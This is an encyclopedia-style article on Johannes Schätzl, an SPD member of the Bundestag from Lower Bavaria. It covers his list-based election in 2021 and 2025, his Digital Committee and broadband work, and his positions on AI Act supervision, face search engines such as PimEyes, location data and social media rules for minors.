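# Johannes Schätzl: Career and Digital Policy of the SPD Bundestag Member from Lower Bavaria

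## Background and election to the Bundestag

Johannes Schätzl is a German politician of the Social Democratic Party (SPD) and a member of the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament. He was born on 10 June 1993 in Hutthurm, a market town about 15 kilometres from the Lower Bavarian city of Passau. He was elected to the 20th Bundestag in September 2021 and re-elected to the 21st in February 2025. Both times he lost in the constituency of Passau but won a seat through the SPD's list for Bavaria. He is also the SPD parliamentary group's digital policy spokesperson (Table.Media, *SPD warns of legal limitations to Dobrindt's cyber defense plans*, 2025).

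### Training and occupation

Schätzl is an *Informatiker*, a German term for both university computer scientists and trained IT specialists. Landkreis Passau's *Bekanntmachung der zugelassenen Kreiswahlvorschläge im Wahlkreis 229 Passau für die Bundestagswahl* (2021), the official list of candidates for his first Bundestag election, gives this as his occupation. He was then living in Hauzenberg, a town in the same district, and was the only one of the eleven candidates with an IT occupation. *Bundestagswahl 2025*, the candidate list from the Bundeswahlleiterin (federal returning officer), lists him as "MdB, Informatiker", where MdB stands for member of the Bundestag.

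The Bundestag's master data on its members add data analysis to computing. OpenSanctions, a database of sanctioned persons and holders of public office, mirrors those data. (Legislators are in it because of their office. An entry does not mean that anyone has imposed sanctions on them.)

Schätzl studied at the University of Passau. The flyer for an April 2025 webinar, Neuburger Gesprächskreis' *Neuordnung nach der Bundestagswahl* (2025), congratulates the university's "(newly) elected" members of the Bundestag and names Schätzl, Katrin Uhlig of the Greens and Luke Hoß of the Left party. It does not give their subjects or degrees.

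### How members divide the work

Bundestag members from the same party, or from allied parties, work together in a parliamentary group (*Fraktion*). The Christian Democratic Union (CDU) and its Bavarian sister party, the Christian Social Union (CSU), form one group, and the SPD's members form another. Each group tries to agree on a common position before votes and assigns its members to committees.

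Committees bring together members of the different parliamentary groups to examine bills and reports in detail before the whole Bundestag votes. One committee takes the lead on each item and others advise it. A typical case appears in the minutes of the Digital Committee's meeting on 10 May 2023, the Bundestag's *Protokoll der 37. Sitzung* (2023). The interior committee took the lead on a European paper about an "interoperable Europe", in which public authorities' computer systems can work together across borders, and the Digital Committee was one of three advising committees. Schätzl was one of the SPD's ten full members on the Digital Committee. The minutes list deputies, who can stand in for absent full members, in a separate column.

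Within its parliamentary group, the SPD also has a working group (*Arbeitsgruppe*, or AG) for each policy field, where members prepare the position they will take in committee and in public. The spokesperson leads the working group and speaks for the parliamentary group in that field. For example, the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's press release on the government's digital strategy, *Mit der Digitalstrategie steht der Fahrplan* (2022), is headed "AG Digitales", followed by the name of Jens Zimmermann, who was digital policy spokesperson at the time.

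A rapporteur (*Berichterstatter*) has a narrower job: he or she handles a particular bill or subject for the parliamentary group, follows it through committee, and discusses the wording with the other groups' rapporteurs. One member can be rapporteur for several subjects, and a spokesperson can also be a rapporteur.

None of these roles includes the power to decide government policy. A spokesperson gives the view of only one parliamentary group, and a coalition partner may well hold a different one.

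### Two votes on one ballot

German voters have two votes. With the first vote (*Erststimme*), they choose a person to represent their constituency, and the candidate with the most votes comes first, even without a majority. With the second vote (*Zweitstimme*), they choose a party's state list, which ranks its candidates in one federal state. Landkreis Passau's sample ballot for the 2025 election, *Stimmzettel für die Wahl zum Deutschen Bundestag*, has separate columns for the two votes and a note that the second is decisive for the distribution of seats among the parties.

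A party's second votes nationwide determine how many seats it gets. Those seats go to the party's state lists in proportion to the second votes from each state. Within a state, candidates who won their constituencies take their seats first. The remaining seats go to candidates on the list from the top down, skipping anyone who already has a seat.

A candidate who loses the constituency therefore still enters the Bundestag if the party wins enough seats to reach his or her place on the list. The margin of the constituency defeat makes no difference.

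The Passau constituency covers the city of Passau and most of the surrounding district. The CSU has won it at every federal election since 1949, so SPD candidates there have been able to enter the Bundestag only through their party's list.

### 2021: second in Passau, 17th on the list

In 2021, Schätzl ran against Andreas Scheuer of the CSU, then federal transport minister, who had held the constituency since 2005. According to the Bundeswahlleiterin, Scheuer won 41,530 first votes (30.7%) and Schätzl 28,341 (20.9%).

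Scheuer's share of the first votes had fallen by 16.8 percentage points since 2017, to the lowest that any CSU candidate has had in Passau, and he received 2,685 fewer first votes than his party received second votes. The SPD gained little of what he lost, as its share of the first votes rose by only 2.0 points. The Free Voters, a party with roots in local politics, took 12.7% after not fielding a candidate in Passau in 2017. The SPD candidate still finished 13,189 votes behind Scheuer.

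Schätzl won his seat through the SPD's Bavarian list, though his place on it was not a safe one. Wen Wählen?'s voter guide *Johannes Schätzl (SPD)*, whose policy questions he did not answer, puts him at number 17. The SPD therefore had to win enough seats in Bavaria for the list to reach the 17th name. Its 23,892 second votes in Passau, 17.6% of the total there, counted towards this in the same way as its second votes elsewhere in Bavaria, but Schätzl's own 28,341 first votes did not count towards it.

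The size of the Bundestag also helped. Under the 2021 rules, every constituency winner kept the seat, even if the party then had more seats than its second votes justified. The other parties received compensation seats to restore the proportions. Mehltretter (2023), an SPD member of the Bundestag, explained in a newsletter that Bavaria was a large part of the reason, because the CSU had won 45 constituencies there with 31.7% of the second votes. Across Germany, there were 138 surplus and compensation seats. Extra seats allow candidates further down each party's list to enter the Bundestag, which matters more for a candidate in 17th place than for one near the top. The Passau figures do not show whether Schätzl would have missed out without them.

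### 2025: fewer votes, a safer place

Schätzl lost votes at the 2025 federal election and finished further from winning the constituency. The percentages for that year are based on the official count in Landkreis Passau's *Bekanntmachung des endgültigen Wahlergebnisses zur Bundestagswahl am 23. Februar 2025* (2025).

| Passau | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| CSU candidate, first votes | 41,530 (30.7%) | 58,538 (40.8%) |
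| AfD candidate, first votes | 16,215 (12.0%) | 33,776 (23.5%) |
| Schätzl, first votes | 28,341 (20.9%) | 20,121 (14.0%) |
| SPD, second votes | 23,892 (17.6%) | 13,904 (9.7%) |
| Turnout | 76.9% | 81.8% |
| Schätzl's place on the Bavarian SPD list | 17 | 3 |

Schätzl came third, behind Johann Koller of the CSU, a farmer and innkeeper, and Erhard Brucker of the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD). He received 8,220 fewer votes than in 2021, although more people voted.

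Between 2021 and 2025, the SPD's second votes in Passau fell by 9,988, or about 42%, while Schätzl's first votes fell by 29%. He won 119 first votes for every 100 SPD second votes in 2021 and 145 in 2025.

Some of that gap may reflect Schätzl's personal standing after a term in parliament, and some is probably due to tactical voting. The Greens, the Left and the Free Democrats (FDP) together won about 5,500 more second votes than their candidates won first votes. Some of those voters may have given their first vote to the SPD candidate because he had a better chance than their own. Another 1,900 or so people gave their second vote to small parties that had no candidate in Passau, so they had to choose a candidate from outside those parties if they wanted to use their first vote. The count does not show how individual voters combined their two votes, so the share of each cause is a guess.

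Support for the SPD in the area has remained low. In the district council election of March 2026, the party won 6 of 70 seats with just under 9% of the votes, according to Landkreis Passau's *Bekanntmachung des abschließenden Ergebnisses der Wahl des Kreistags am 8. März 2026* (2026). The CSU won 23 seats and the AfD 13. The comparison is loose because the city of Passau does not vote for the district council, and local elections involve different lists and voter loyalties.

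Schätzl kept his seat in the Bundestag because he moved from 17th to third place on the SPD's Bavarian list, behind Carsten Träger and Bärbel Kofler. The ballot shows the first five names on each party's list, so his name appeared on ballots throughout Bavaria. In Passau it appeared twice, because he was also the constituency candidate there.

Third place on the Bavarian list would have given Schätzl a seat even if the SPD had done much worse in 2025, while 17th place would probably not have been enough. The Bundestag had 736 seats after the 2021 election, but the electoral reform it passed in March 2023 fixed the number at 630 and abolished surplus and compensation seats. If the SPD's share had fallen across Bavaria as it did in Passau, from 17.6% to 9.7%, the lower share and the smaller Bundestag together would have left the Bavarian list with a little less than half as many members as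 in 2021. For 17th place to be enough in 2025, the 2021 list would have had to reach about number 36, and the SPD was nowhere near that with a share close to its Passau result. The figure is rough, because Passau is only one constituency and the party may have held up better in the cities, but it is hard to find assumptions under which 17th place would have been safe.

Under the same reform, coming first in a constituency no longer guarantees a seat, because the party also needs enough second votes in the state to cover it. The change did not affect Schätzl, who had not come first, or Koller, whose win was covered.

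The sample ballot is inconsistent about the election date and constituency number. In some places it has "23. Februar 2021" and 229, which was Passau's number in 2021, and in others it has the correct year, 2025, and number, 228. The errors look like leftovers from an older template, since the text still contains a file name from the 2021 election in Hamburg. The official notice of candidates from Landkreis Passau (2025) has the correct date and number throughout.

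### Who represents Passau

Schätzl has never been the directly elected Bundestag member for Passau, although some encyclopedia entries say he represents the district. The CSU won the constituency with Scheuer in 2021 and Koller in 2025.

The confusion is understandable because several members of the Bundestag can have stood in the same constituency, though only one won it. Hoß, the Left's candidate in Passau in 2025, is another example. He won 4,161 first votes, not quite 3%, but has a seat in the Bundestag because he was fourth on his party's Bavarian list.

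## Digital Committee work, broadband policy and the move to spokesperson

Besides his seat on the Digital Committee, Schätzl sat on the Committee on Food and Agriculture in his first term. In February 2022 he joined the advisory board of the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), which regulates telecommunications, energy, post and rail. The agency and the Digital Committee both deal with who gets a usable internet connection, how soon, and who pays for it.

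### What the agency's advisory board can do

The board has 16 members from the Bundestag and 16 from the states, as Helfrich (2022) told his constituents in *Bericht aus Berlin* after the Bundestag elected him to it. Members seem to see the seat partly as a way to represent their region. Helfrich, a Christian Democrat, was pleased that his state, Schleswig-Holstein, would have three people on the board.

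The board proposes the agency's president and vice-presidents, but the federal government has the final say. The board can demand information from the agency and apply for regulatory measures, and the agency must consult it on some decisions about radio frequencies for mobile networks. It cannot overrule the agency. Chambers inside the agency decide individual cases, such as what one network operator may charge another, and board members have no vote on these prices or on complaints. EU law also protects the regulator from political instructions.

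Schätzl sits on the agency's older advisory board. Since 2024 the agency has also had a separate advisory board for its work on digital services. Its members come from civil society, research and business, according to SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Mitglieder des Beirates bei der Koordinierungsstelle für digitale Dienste nach dem Digitalen-Dienste-Gesetz* (2024).

### A legal minimum for internet access

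The German news site netzpolitik.org lists its reports on three disputes over networks under Schätzl's name in its keyword index, *Schlagwort*. The index contains no statement by him on any of the disputes. The aims of the coalition at the time (SPD, Greens and FDP) are easier to establish, though he may not have agreed with all of them.

One dispute was over the minimum internet speed the law should guarantee. Since December 2021, people in Germany have had a legal right to a basic internet connection at home. A regulation sets the minimum speeds, and at first it required only 10 megabits per second (Mbit/s) for downloads. Changing the regulation requires the consent of the Digital Committee and the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, so committee members have more influence here than over most technical rules.

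If no company offers a household an adequate connection, the agency can oblige one to do so. According to heise online's *Right to fast internet*, it first did this in March 2024, after a year's delay, for a household in Lower Saxony. The government disclosed the case in reply to questions from the CDU/CSU group, then in opposition. The group complained in a paper published by the Bundestag (2024) that the coalition had reduced the right to an absurdity. The digital ministry rejected the criticism.

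The coalition's parliamentary groups wanted a minimum of 15 Mbit/s for downloads and 5 Mbit/s for uploads, with a review every year, according to Basic Tutorials' *Change to the right to fast internet*. The Bundesnetzagentur also recommended a better minimum in its *Prüfbericht* (2024), which considered people's everyday lives as well as the criteria in the law.

Bitkom (2024), the association of Germany's digital companies, objected to this, arguing that the review had confirmed 10 Mbit/s as sufficient for the services that the law lists. It also cited the agency's statement at a Digital Committee hearing that the expert reports did not really show a need for change. In Bitkom's view, the legal right is meant as a safety net, not as a way to bring everyone up to a modern standard.

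Bitkom had a point on the narrow legal test, but the argument for more speed was stronger for households with several people online at once, as is common. At the end of 2024, the legal minimum rose to the speeds the coalition groups had wanted, 15 Mbit/s for downloads and 5 Mbit/s for uploads. But enforcement had barely begun, and a higher minimum does little for a household that waits years for the agency to enforce it.

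### One word in the network-building law

The second dispute was over permits. A new mast or cable may need approval under nature conservation, monument protection, water or road traffic law. Bitkom complained in *Schnelleren Netzausbau nicht weiter verzögern* (2024) that approval took many months, too often years, and was sometimes never granted.

The government planned a law to speed this up, but the digital and environment ministries argued for a year over whether network building should count as being of "overriding" (*überragend*) public interest. Fetzer, a professor at the University of Mannheim, explained the effect of the word in a statement for the Bundestag. An authority deciding on a permit weighs network building against other interests, such as protecting a habitat. If network building has this status, it takes priority in principle, and the authority can put another interest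 first only if that interest is at least as weighty in the particular case.

In July 2024, the cabinet approved a bill that treated mobile and fixed networks differently, and the companies that lay fibre were unhappy. BREKO, an association of fibre network companies, supported the bill's aim but doubted that it would noticeably speed up construction. On the day of the cabinet decision, BREKO (2024) also criticised the lack of rules for switching from copper to fibre, because it feared that Deutsche Telekom would time the shutdown of its copper network to hurt competitors.

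The Bundestag first debated the bill that autumn. According to the Bundestag's *Regierung will Rahmenbedingungen für TK-Netzausbau verbessern*, Maik Außendorf of the Greens called it a great bill, although it had taken a while. Eugen Schmidt of the AfD said its terms were vague, since "uninterrupted" mobile coverage could mean anything or nothing, and that this would lead to long court cases.

The coalition broke up in November 2024, before the Bundestag had passed the bill. Unfinished bills lapse at the end of a parliamentary term, so the next government had to start again.

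By June 2025 the new coalition already had a bill before the Bundestag that declared network building to be in the overriding public interest, whatever the technology, a provision the consumer federation vzbv (2025) welcomed. Just under 40% of private households had a fibre connection in mid-2024, and the target is full coverage by 2030. *Politischer Bericht*, a briefing from the SPD group's chair to its members (Miersch, 2025), listed faster building of mobile and fibre networks on the agenda for the last week of June, and the Bundestag passed the bill that week. Fibre companies therefore got more from the second attempt than they would have from the first, but had to wait another year.

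### Three billion euros or one

The federal government also subsidises fibre in places where companies would not build at their own expense. In 2024 Stefan Schnorr, state secretary in the digital ministry, announced plans to cut this funding from about 3 billion euros a year to 1 billion. Members of the Bundestag and state governments protested strongly, and netzpolitik.org wrote that the dispute might put the 2025 budget at risk.

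Five industry associations had already proposed the 1 billion figure in December 2023, as a cap for 2024 to 2026, in Bitkom's *Vorstoß der Digitalverbände* (2023). They argued that construction firms had limited capacity, so the state could save 6 billion euros over the three years without reducing the number of new connections.

Subsidies have indeed paid for only a small part of the network, about 12% of existing fibre coverage according to *Universaldienst und flächendeckende Glasfaserversorgung*, a study by the communications research institute WIK. But they matter more to villages that no company wants to connect than this average suggests. The subsidy programme had existed for nearly ten years, but most of the money had been paid out only in the last few, according to netzpolitik.org's *Schlagwort* page on broadband. A cut would have come just as building was getting under way.

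The coalition collapsed before the Bundestag voted on that government's 2025 budget. The protest may have made the cut harder to pass, but its effect was never tested in a vote.

### From Zimmermann to Schätzl

Jens Zimmermann was the SPD group's digital policy spokesperson in the 20th Bundestag and still held the post in July 2024. The Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 46. Sitzung* (2023) lists both him and Schätzl as members of the Digital Committee. Schätzl succeeded him as spokesperson in the 21st Bundestag.

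On 7 May 2025 the new SPD group elected Armand Zorn as one of its deputy chairs, with 104 of 117 votes. His responsibilities include digital affairs, the economy, energy and transport. The announcement, SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Wahl des Geschäftsführenden Vorstandes* (2025), does not cover the spokespersons of the working groups. The group elected its committee members the following week, according to a newsletter by Schmidt (2025), another deputy chair. Zorn and Schätzl both spoke for the SPD in that month's debate on digital affairs and state modernisation, according to the Bundestag's *Plenarprotokoll 21/5*.

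Schätzl probably became spokesperson around then, though the exact date is unclear. He had the post by 29 October 2025, when Table.Media called him spokesperson. The working group probably chose him itself, since the SPD's climate and energy working group had elected Mehltretter as its deputy spokesperson a year earlier (Mehltretter, 2024).

As a deputy chair, Zorn ranks above Schätzl. This explains why Zorn is now only a substitute on the Digital Committee, after being a full member in the previous term. Schmidt wrote that she had no full committee seat either, because those seats go to the specialists in the working groups.

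### A smaller SPD on a committee with a wider remit

The committee is now called Digital Affairs and State Modernisation, like the ministry that the new government set up in May 2025. Hansjörg Durz of the CSU chairs it. The Bundestag's *Wortprotokollauszug der 14. Sitzung* (2026) lists the SPD's full members as Schätzl, Daniel Bettermann, Parsa Marvi, Matthias David Mieves, Carolin Wagner and Maja Wallstein. Marvi, Mieves and Wagner also served with him in the previous term. The substitutes include Nancy Faeser, the former interior minister.

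| Full members with a vote | October 2023 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SPD | 10 | 6 |
| CDU/CSU | 9 | 10 |
| Greens | 5 | 4 |
| FDP | 4 | none |
| AfD | 4 | 7 |
| Left | 2 | 3 |
| Governing groups together | 19 of 34 | 16 of 30 |

The added term "state modernisation" covers many policy areas. When the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, presented his plans for 2026 to the committee, he began with fewer reporting duties for businesses and simpler administration. He then turned to digital public services, network infrastructure and digital sovereignty (less dependence on foreign technology), followed by growth through artificial intelligence. Schätzl's working group, which has the same double title, has to follow all of this with fewer members than before.

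The SPD also nominated him for two advisory boards linked to his field. In September 2025 it proposed him for another term on the Federal Network Agency's advisory board, with Bettermann as his deputy, according to the Bundestag's *Wahl von Mitgliedern des Beirats bei der Bundesnetzagentur* (2025). Two months later it put him forward for the advisory board of the Stiftung Datenschutz, a federal foundation for data protection, as the Bundestag's *Wahl von Mitgliedern des Beirates der Stiftung Datenschutz* (2025) shows. These papers record only the nominations, but the Bundestag normally elects the governing groups' candidates.

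### What a governing group's spokesperson can change

Like Schätzl, Zimmermann spoke for a governing group, but the SPD was then the largest group on the committee. It now has six full members, while its coalition partner CDU/CSU has ten. In both terms another party has run the digital ministry, the FDP until the coalition broke up in 2024 and the CDU since 2025.

A spokesperson can influence a government plan before the cabinet adopts it. In 2022 Zimmermann said the government had added a system for managing software security flaws to its digital strategy because of his group's comments on the first draft. The Bundestag did not need to vote on the strategy, so the group could only try to persuade the government.

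The group has more power over bills, because the government needs its votes. Once a bill reaches the Bundestag, the rapporteurs of the governing groups negotiate changes, which the committee adopts with the coalition's majority. Schätzl was both rapporteur and spokesperson for the bill on NIS-2, an EU directive on cybersecurity. The government's draft made basic security standards binding for the ministries and the Chancellery. Parliament extended them to the whole federal administration, according to a press release from the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion. Schätzl said he was very glad about what parliament had achieved for critical infrastructure as well. The press release comes from one of the negotiating parties and does not distinguish his contribution from those of the other rapporteurs.

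In November 2025 the cabinet adopted a package to cut bureaucracy, and Schätzl's working group welcomed it the same day in the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Bürger:innen und Unternehmen werden von überflüssiger Bürokratie entlastet* (2025). Schätzl added that cutting bureaucracy must not be an end in itself and has to make a noticeable difference to people's daily lives. A spokesperson of a governing group often has to express criticism this way, as a standard for a plan the group supports.

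In October 2025 Schätzl was more cautious than most about the cyber defence plans of Interior Minister Alexander Dobrindt, even though Dobrindt's party, the CSU, governs in coalition with the SPD.

The coalition agreement commits CDU/CSU and the SPD to vote the same way in the Bundestag and its committees, even on questions it does not cover. This is a political promise, since the constitution leaves each member free to vote according to conscience. But breaking it would gain Schätzl little on his own committee, because the SPD, the Greens and the Left together have 13 of the 30 votes and cannot pass an amendment against CDU/CSU unless the AfD also votes for it.

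He has a better chance of blocking a proposal. In July 2026 the SPD group opposed a coalition committee plan that would in effect have abolished freedom of information, a subject for which Schätzl is rapporteur, Reuter (2026) reported in *SPD-Fraktion gegen De-facto-Abschaffung der Informationsfreiheit*. The committee, where the leaders of the governing parties settle their disputes, cannot change the law without the Bundestag, where CDU/CSU has no majority of its own.

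## Positions on AI rules, personal data and online platforms

Schätzl gave his main known speech on artificial intelligence on 20 March 2026, when the Bundestag first debated the German law that implements the AI Act. He said the bill dealt with the "banal" questions of who checks that companies follow the rules and how authorities enforce them in practice. Those questions matter more than "banal" suggests, because in October 2026 a face search engine that seems to fit one of the act's bans almost exactly was still online, 20 months after the ban took effect.

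### How the AI Act works in Germany

The AI Act has been in force since 1 August 2024. As an EU regulation it applies directly in every member state, so the Bundestag cannot change its rules. It bans a few practices and sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications or help run a power grid. It also requires transparency for some other systems, such as labels on deepfakes. The European Commission supervises the companies that make general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots.

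Each member state must name the authorities that supervise everything else. Germany was late in doing so, and Rebecca Lenhard of the Greens said in the March debate that the government was already more than half a year behind, according to the Bundestag's *Stenografischer Bericht, 66. Sitzung* (2026).

The implementing law makes the Federal Network Agency the central supervisor, as heise online's *AI Act* reported when the cabinet adopted the draft. Authorities that already check particular products or sectors continue to do so when the products contain AI, and the financial regulator BaFin does the same for much of the financial industry. Digital minister Karsten Wildberger argued that companies would keep their existing contacts and that Germany did not need an "AI super-authority". The Federal Network Agency also runs a help desk for companies, a central complaints office, a centre that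 advises the other authorities, and a "sandbox" where companies can test AI systems under supervision.

The most disputed part is a new chamber inside the agency, the UKIM, which supervises AI in areas where fundamental rights are most at stake, such as biometrics, law enforcement and the courts. An expert quoted by the Science Media Center said the AI Act assigns these areas to the data protection authorities and that the German solution might therefore breach EU law. The Left also objected that the chamber and the agency's leadership were the same people, which would hardly meet the act's requirement of independence.

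### What Schätzl said about the law

Schätzl used a hospital example to explain why the AI Act is needed. He said an AI system that analyses medical images can help diagnose cancer and save lives, but it also affects the choice of treatment and so can profoundly affect a patient's life. For this reason, he wanted Europe to set the standards for the technology. He contrasted this approach with the United States, where he said only the market dominates, and China, where he said only the state does. He argued that people would adopt technology they trust, and that this would be Europe's competitive advantage.

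The last step of Schätzl's argument is the weakest, because he gave no evidence that trust outweighs price or performance outside settings such as hospitals, where it may well help to sell AI. Earlier in the same debate, Wildberger had described a Munich founder whose first customer was an American company because the legal framework in the US was faster and simpler.

Schätzl was more critical on supervision than in the rest of the speech. He called the planned cooperation between authorities understandable, but wanted parliament to examine whether it could define responsibilities more clearly, combine procedures and avoid duplicate structures. He said the important thing is that supervision works in practice, whoever is formally responsible.

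The Digital Committee finished its work on the bill on 10 June 2026, and the Bundestag (2026) passed it the next day. The governing groups had made several changes, which the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026) sets out:

- A joint committee of federal and state authorities is to keep their interpretations of the law in line.
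- The agency's advisory centre can offer training and guidance on inspections without waiting for a request.
- The agency keeps a non-public register of high-risk AI in critical infrastructure.
- The government must review the supervisory structure within 18 months and again within three years.

Some of this addresses Schätzl's concern about coordination. But the division of powers changed little, and a single point of contact for companies remains only a goal, set out in a resolution that accompanies the law. Carolin Wagner was the SPD's rapporteur for the bill, so she, rather than Schätzl, would have led the negotiations for the group.

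In the opposition, the AfD voted against the bill because it considered it too bureaucratic, with 43 new posts, about 49 million euros in extra costs per year and responsibility spread over six federal and 16 state authorities. The Greens voted against it because they thought supervision was too weak and short of resources. The Left abstained.

### Loosening the EU rules

While Germany was still naming its authorities, the EU was negotiating changes to the AI Act as part of the Digital Omnibus package. Wildberger was pushing for changes in Brussels. Hansjörg Durz of the CSU said in the March debate that the act was not yet friendly enough to innovation, and thanked the minister for the relief he had already won for industry. Lenhard accused the government of trying to weaken protections because large technology companies wanted it to.

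Schätzl said he trusted Wildberger to strike the right balance, but argued that deregulation does not guarantee innovation and that clever regulation does not automatically hinder it. The stenographers noted applause from the SPD and Lenhard at this point but none from the CDU/CSU, some of whose members had clapped when he came to the lectern. He was warning the coalition partner, but he left the minister a lot of room because he did not say which changes he would accept or whether he would agree to postpone any of the act's duties.

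Schätzl named three risks of AI already in use: discrimination, opaque decisions, and the current concentration of a great deal of power in the hands of a few people. He has made no known statement on severe AI risks, such as people losing control of advanced systems, or on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

In the Digital Committee in January 2026, Schätzl used the SPD's first turn with Wildberger to raise digital sovereignty and fibre rather than AI. According to the Bundestag, Lenhard asked about the chatbot Grok, which people were using to undress women and children in pictures. Sonja Lemke of the Left asked whether Wildberger stood by his claim that machines were overtaking human intelligence. Wildberger said he did for particular fields, such as programming, but that he had not been talking about artificial general intelligence.

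The Greens brought the subject back to the Bundestag on 25 September 2026 with an *Aktuelle Stunde*, a short debate on a topical issue. Members debated whether developers in Germany have enough freedom and whether the state is keeping its promise to protect people. Speakers from several groups thanked the Greens, according to the Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Debatte im Bundestag* (2026). It is unclear whether Schätzl spoke.

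### PimEyes and the ban on scraped face databases

PimEyes is a search engine for faces. A user uploads a photo and within seconds gets pictures of similar faces, with links to the websites where they appear. The software measures features such as the distances between eyes, nose and mouth, and compares them with those of billions of faces it has found online. *Ein Verbot, das niemand durchsetzt* (Köver, 2026) reports that a subscription for 32.90 euros a month allows up to 75 searches a day. Since the links often lead to a name, a home town or an employer, a snapshot taken on the street can be enough to identify a stranger. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, warns that this invites stalking and intimidation.

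The AI Act bans AI systems that build or expand facial recognition databases through untargeted scraping of images from the internet or surveillance cameras. The ban covers building the database, so an authority does not have to show that anyone misused the results. The European Parliament had pushed for the ban, arguing that face search engines add to a feeling of mass surveillance and endanger privacy. Köver considers it very likely that PimEyes relies on the banned technique, and the Left argued in a Bundestag motion that such tools break both the AI Act and EU data protection law. The Federal Network Agency has not announced a finding.

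For most of the time since the ban took effect on 2 February 2025, the reason for inaction was that Germany had no authority in charge. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that studies automated decisions, pointed out in its comments on the draft law that there was not even an office to take complaints.

That excuse stopped applying in summer 2026, when the implementing law gave the job to the Federal Network Agency. The agency can open an investigation on its own initiative, starting with whether the ban covers PimEyes, and can demand information and documents from the company. By October it had received one complaint. When asked about the case, it said it does not comment on planned or current proceedings, so it may already be investigating, but nothing public indicates that it is.

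Data protection law has not produced better results so far. Someone complained about PimEyes to Hamburg's data protection authority in July 2020. The authority considers the company's practices illegal but has not taken effective action because the company seems to be based in Dubai, according to *No action taken against PimEyes* by the Austrian privacy organisation noyb. The organisation has sued the authority over this. The Federal Network Agency would face the same difficulty, because although the AI Act also covers foreign companies that offer their systems in the EU, a fine would be hard to collect from one in Dubai.

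Köver accuses the federal government of manoeuvring around the ban. The government has an interest in the ban because it has been planning to let the police compare faces with pictures on the internet. In *Braucht die Polizei eine Datenbank zum biometrischen Abgleich?*, a technical opinion for AlgorithmWatch, Lewandowski (2025) examined whether this is possible without a banned type of database. He wrote that the AI Act allows no exceptions for such databases and that national plans for matching faces with internet images would conflict with it.

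The Greens wanted the Bundestag to rule out national projects of this sort. In the Digital Committee, the SPD voted with CDU/CSU and the AfD to reject the Greens' resolution. The vote is weak evidence of the SPD's view of face databases, since the resolution contained 21 demands and governing groups routinely reject the opposition's texts. But the SPD also left the demand out of its joint resolution with CDU/CSU.

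The *Schlagwort* index also links Schätzl to Köver's article but does not give his view on what should be done about PimEyes. In March, he had set the test of whether supervision works in practice. By that test, Germany had achieved nothing on PimEyes by October.

Enforcement may also become a problem for the EU ban on software that produces sexualised deepfakes of people without their consent, which took effect on 2 December 2026. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, again asked who would enforce the ban and how likely it was to succeed.

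### Location data and the data protection authorities

The trade in phone location data raises a similar problem, because the company that authorities can reach may not be the one that collected the data. netzpolitik.org had obtained billions of location records from phones in Germany through Datarade, a Berlin data marketplace. Politicians warned of a danger to national security. Location records can show where a phone is at night and during working hours, which may be enough to identify a soldier or an intelligence officer. A year later, the marketplace was still giving sellers of such data a platform, according to *Schlagwort*.

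A data marketplace can connect buyers and sellers without handling the data itself. Most duties in data protection law fall on whoever processes personal data or decides how others process it, so a marketplace is harder to hold responsible than an app or a data broker. A German authority can act against a company in Berlin far more easily than one in Dubai, but only if there is a legal duty to enforce.

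The index also links Schätzl to this report and to its report on the coalition's plans to reform data protection supervision, again without a statement by him in either case. In Germany, a federal commissioner mainly supervises federal authorities, while state authorities supervise most private companies. Businesses complain that the state authorities sometimes interpret the same law differently. The coalition wants to reorganise supervision in the interest of business, and the obvious way to do that is to move responsibility for companies to the federal commissioner.

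A single data protection authority could give companies one answer, but it would take supervision away from offices that know the local firms, and a mistaken or timid decision would apply throughout the country. The alternative is to keep the state authorities and bind them more closely to common decisions. When netzpolitik.org wrote about the plans, the SPD and the state commissioners had made concrete proposals, while CDU/CSU had not revealed its own. The site feared that the government would dismantle the federal structure. It is not known which model Schätzl prefers. His call in March for clearer responsibilities and fewer duplicate structures concerned AI supervision, so it is not good evidence that he supports centralising data protection.

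### Social media for minors

Schätzl's role in the debate on children and social media is easier to document, though he shares it with others. In February 2026 the SPD's parliamentary group and the party published the discussion paper "Sichere soziale Medien" (safe social media). Jasmina Hostert, the spokesperson for family and youth policy, presented it in the SPD-Fraktion's press release *Starker Schutz, klare Regeln* (2026), which does not name Schätzl.

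On 24 June, an expert commission on protecting children and young people in the digital world gave its recommendations to Karin Prien, the CDU minister for education and family affairs. Schätzl, Hostert, health spokesperson Christos Pantazis and Nancy Faeser, the rapporteur for the subject, welcomed them the same day in a joint statement, the SPD-Fraktion's *Kinder- und Jugendschutz in der digitalen Welt stärken* (2026). They noted that the recommendations broadly agreed with the SPD's paper, and they backed Prien's call for an age limit. Because all four signed the statement, it does not show which parts Schätzl contributed.

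The June statement is softer than the February release in several places.

| | February 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Youngest users | No use under 14 | Ban for children "up to 14" |
| Ages 14 to 16 | Youth versions without manipulative feeds, endless scrolling or reward mechanisms | Access rules graded by age, limits on addictive design |
| Recommendation algorithms | Only with the user's explicit consent, at any age | "Genuine choice" for users |
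| Age checks | Reliable, using as little data as possible | Reliable and compliant with data protection law |
| If the EU does not act | National measures if there is no progress by summer 2026 | The group "reserves" a national rule if there is no success in 2026 |

The rule on algorithms would change the most for adults. Platforms usually choose what to show by predicting what will keep a user watching. Under the February plan, this kind of selection would be off until the user switched it on. "Genuine choice" could mean the same thing, or it could mean a setting that users have to find and change themselves, which far fewer people would probably do. The four signatories referred readers to the February paper for details, so the shorter wording does not necessarily weaken the proposal.

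Privacy is an obvious objection. A platform cannot keep out 13-year-olds without checking everyone's age, so adults would have to prove theirs too. If they uploaded an identity card or a face scan, platforms would hold more sensitive data than before. The SPD replies that the checks must use as little data as possible. This is technically feasible, because a trusted service can confirm that someone is over 14 without passing on a name or date of birth. Germany's planned digital wallet, which Wildberger told the Bundestag would launch on 2 January 2027, could in principle do that. The wallet would not stop an older sibling from lending a phone, and the scheme would also have to work for 14-year-olds and for adults who do not want a wallet.

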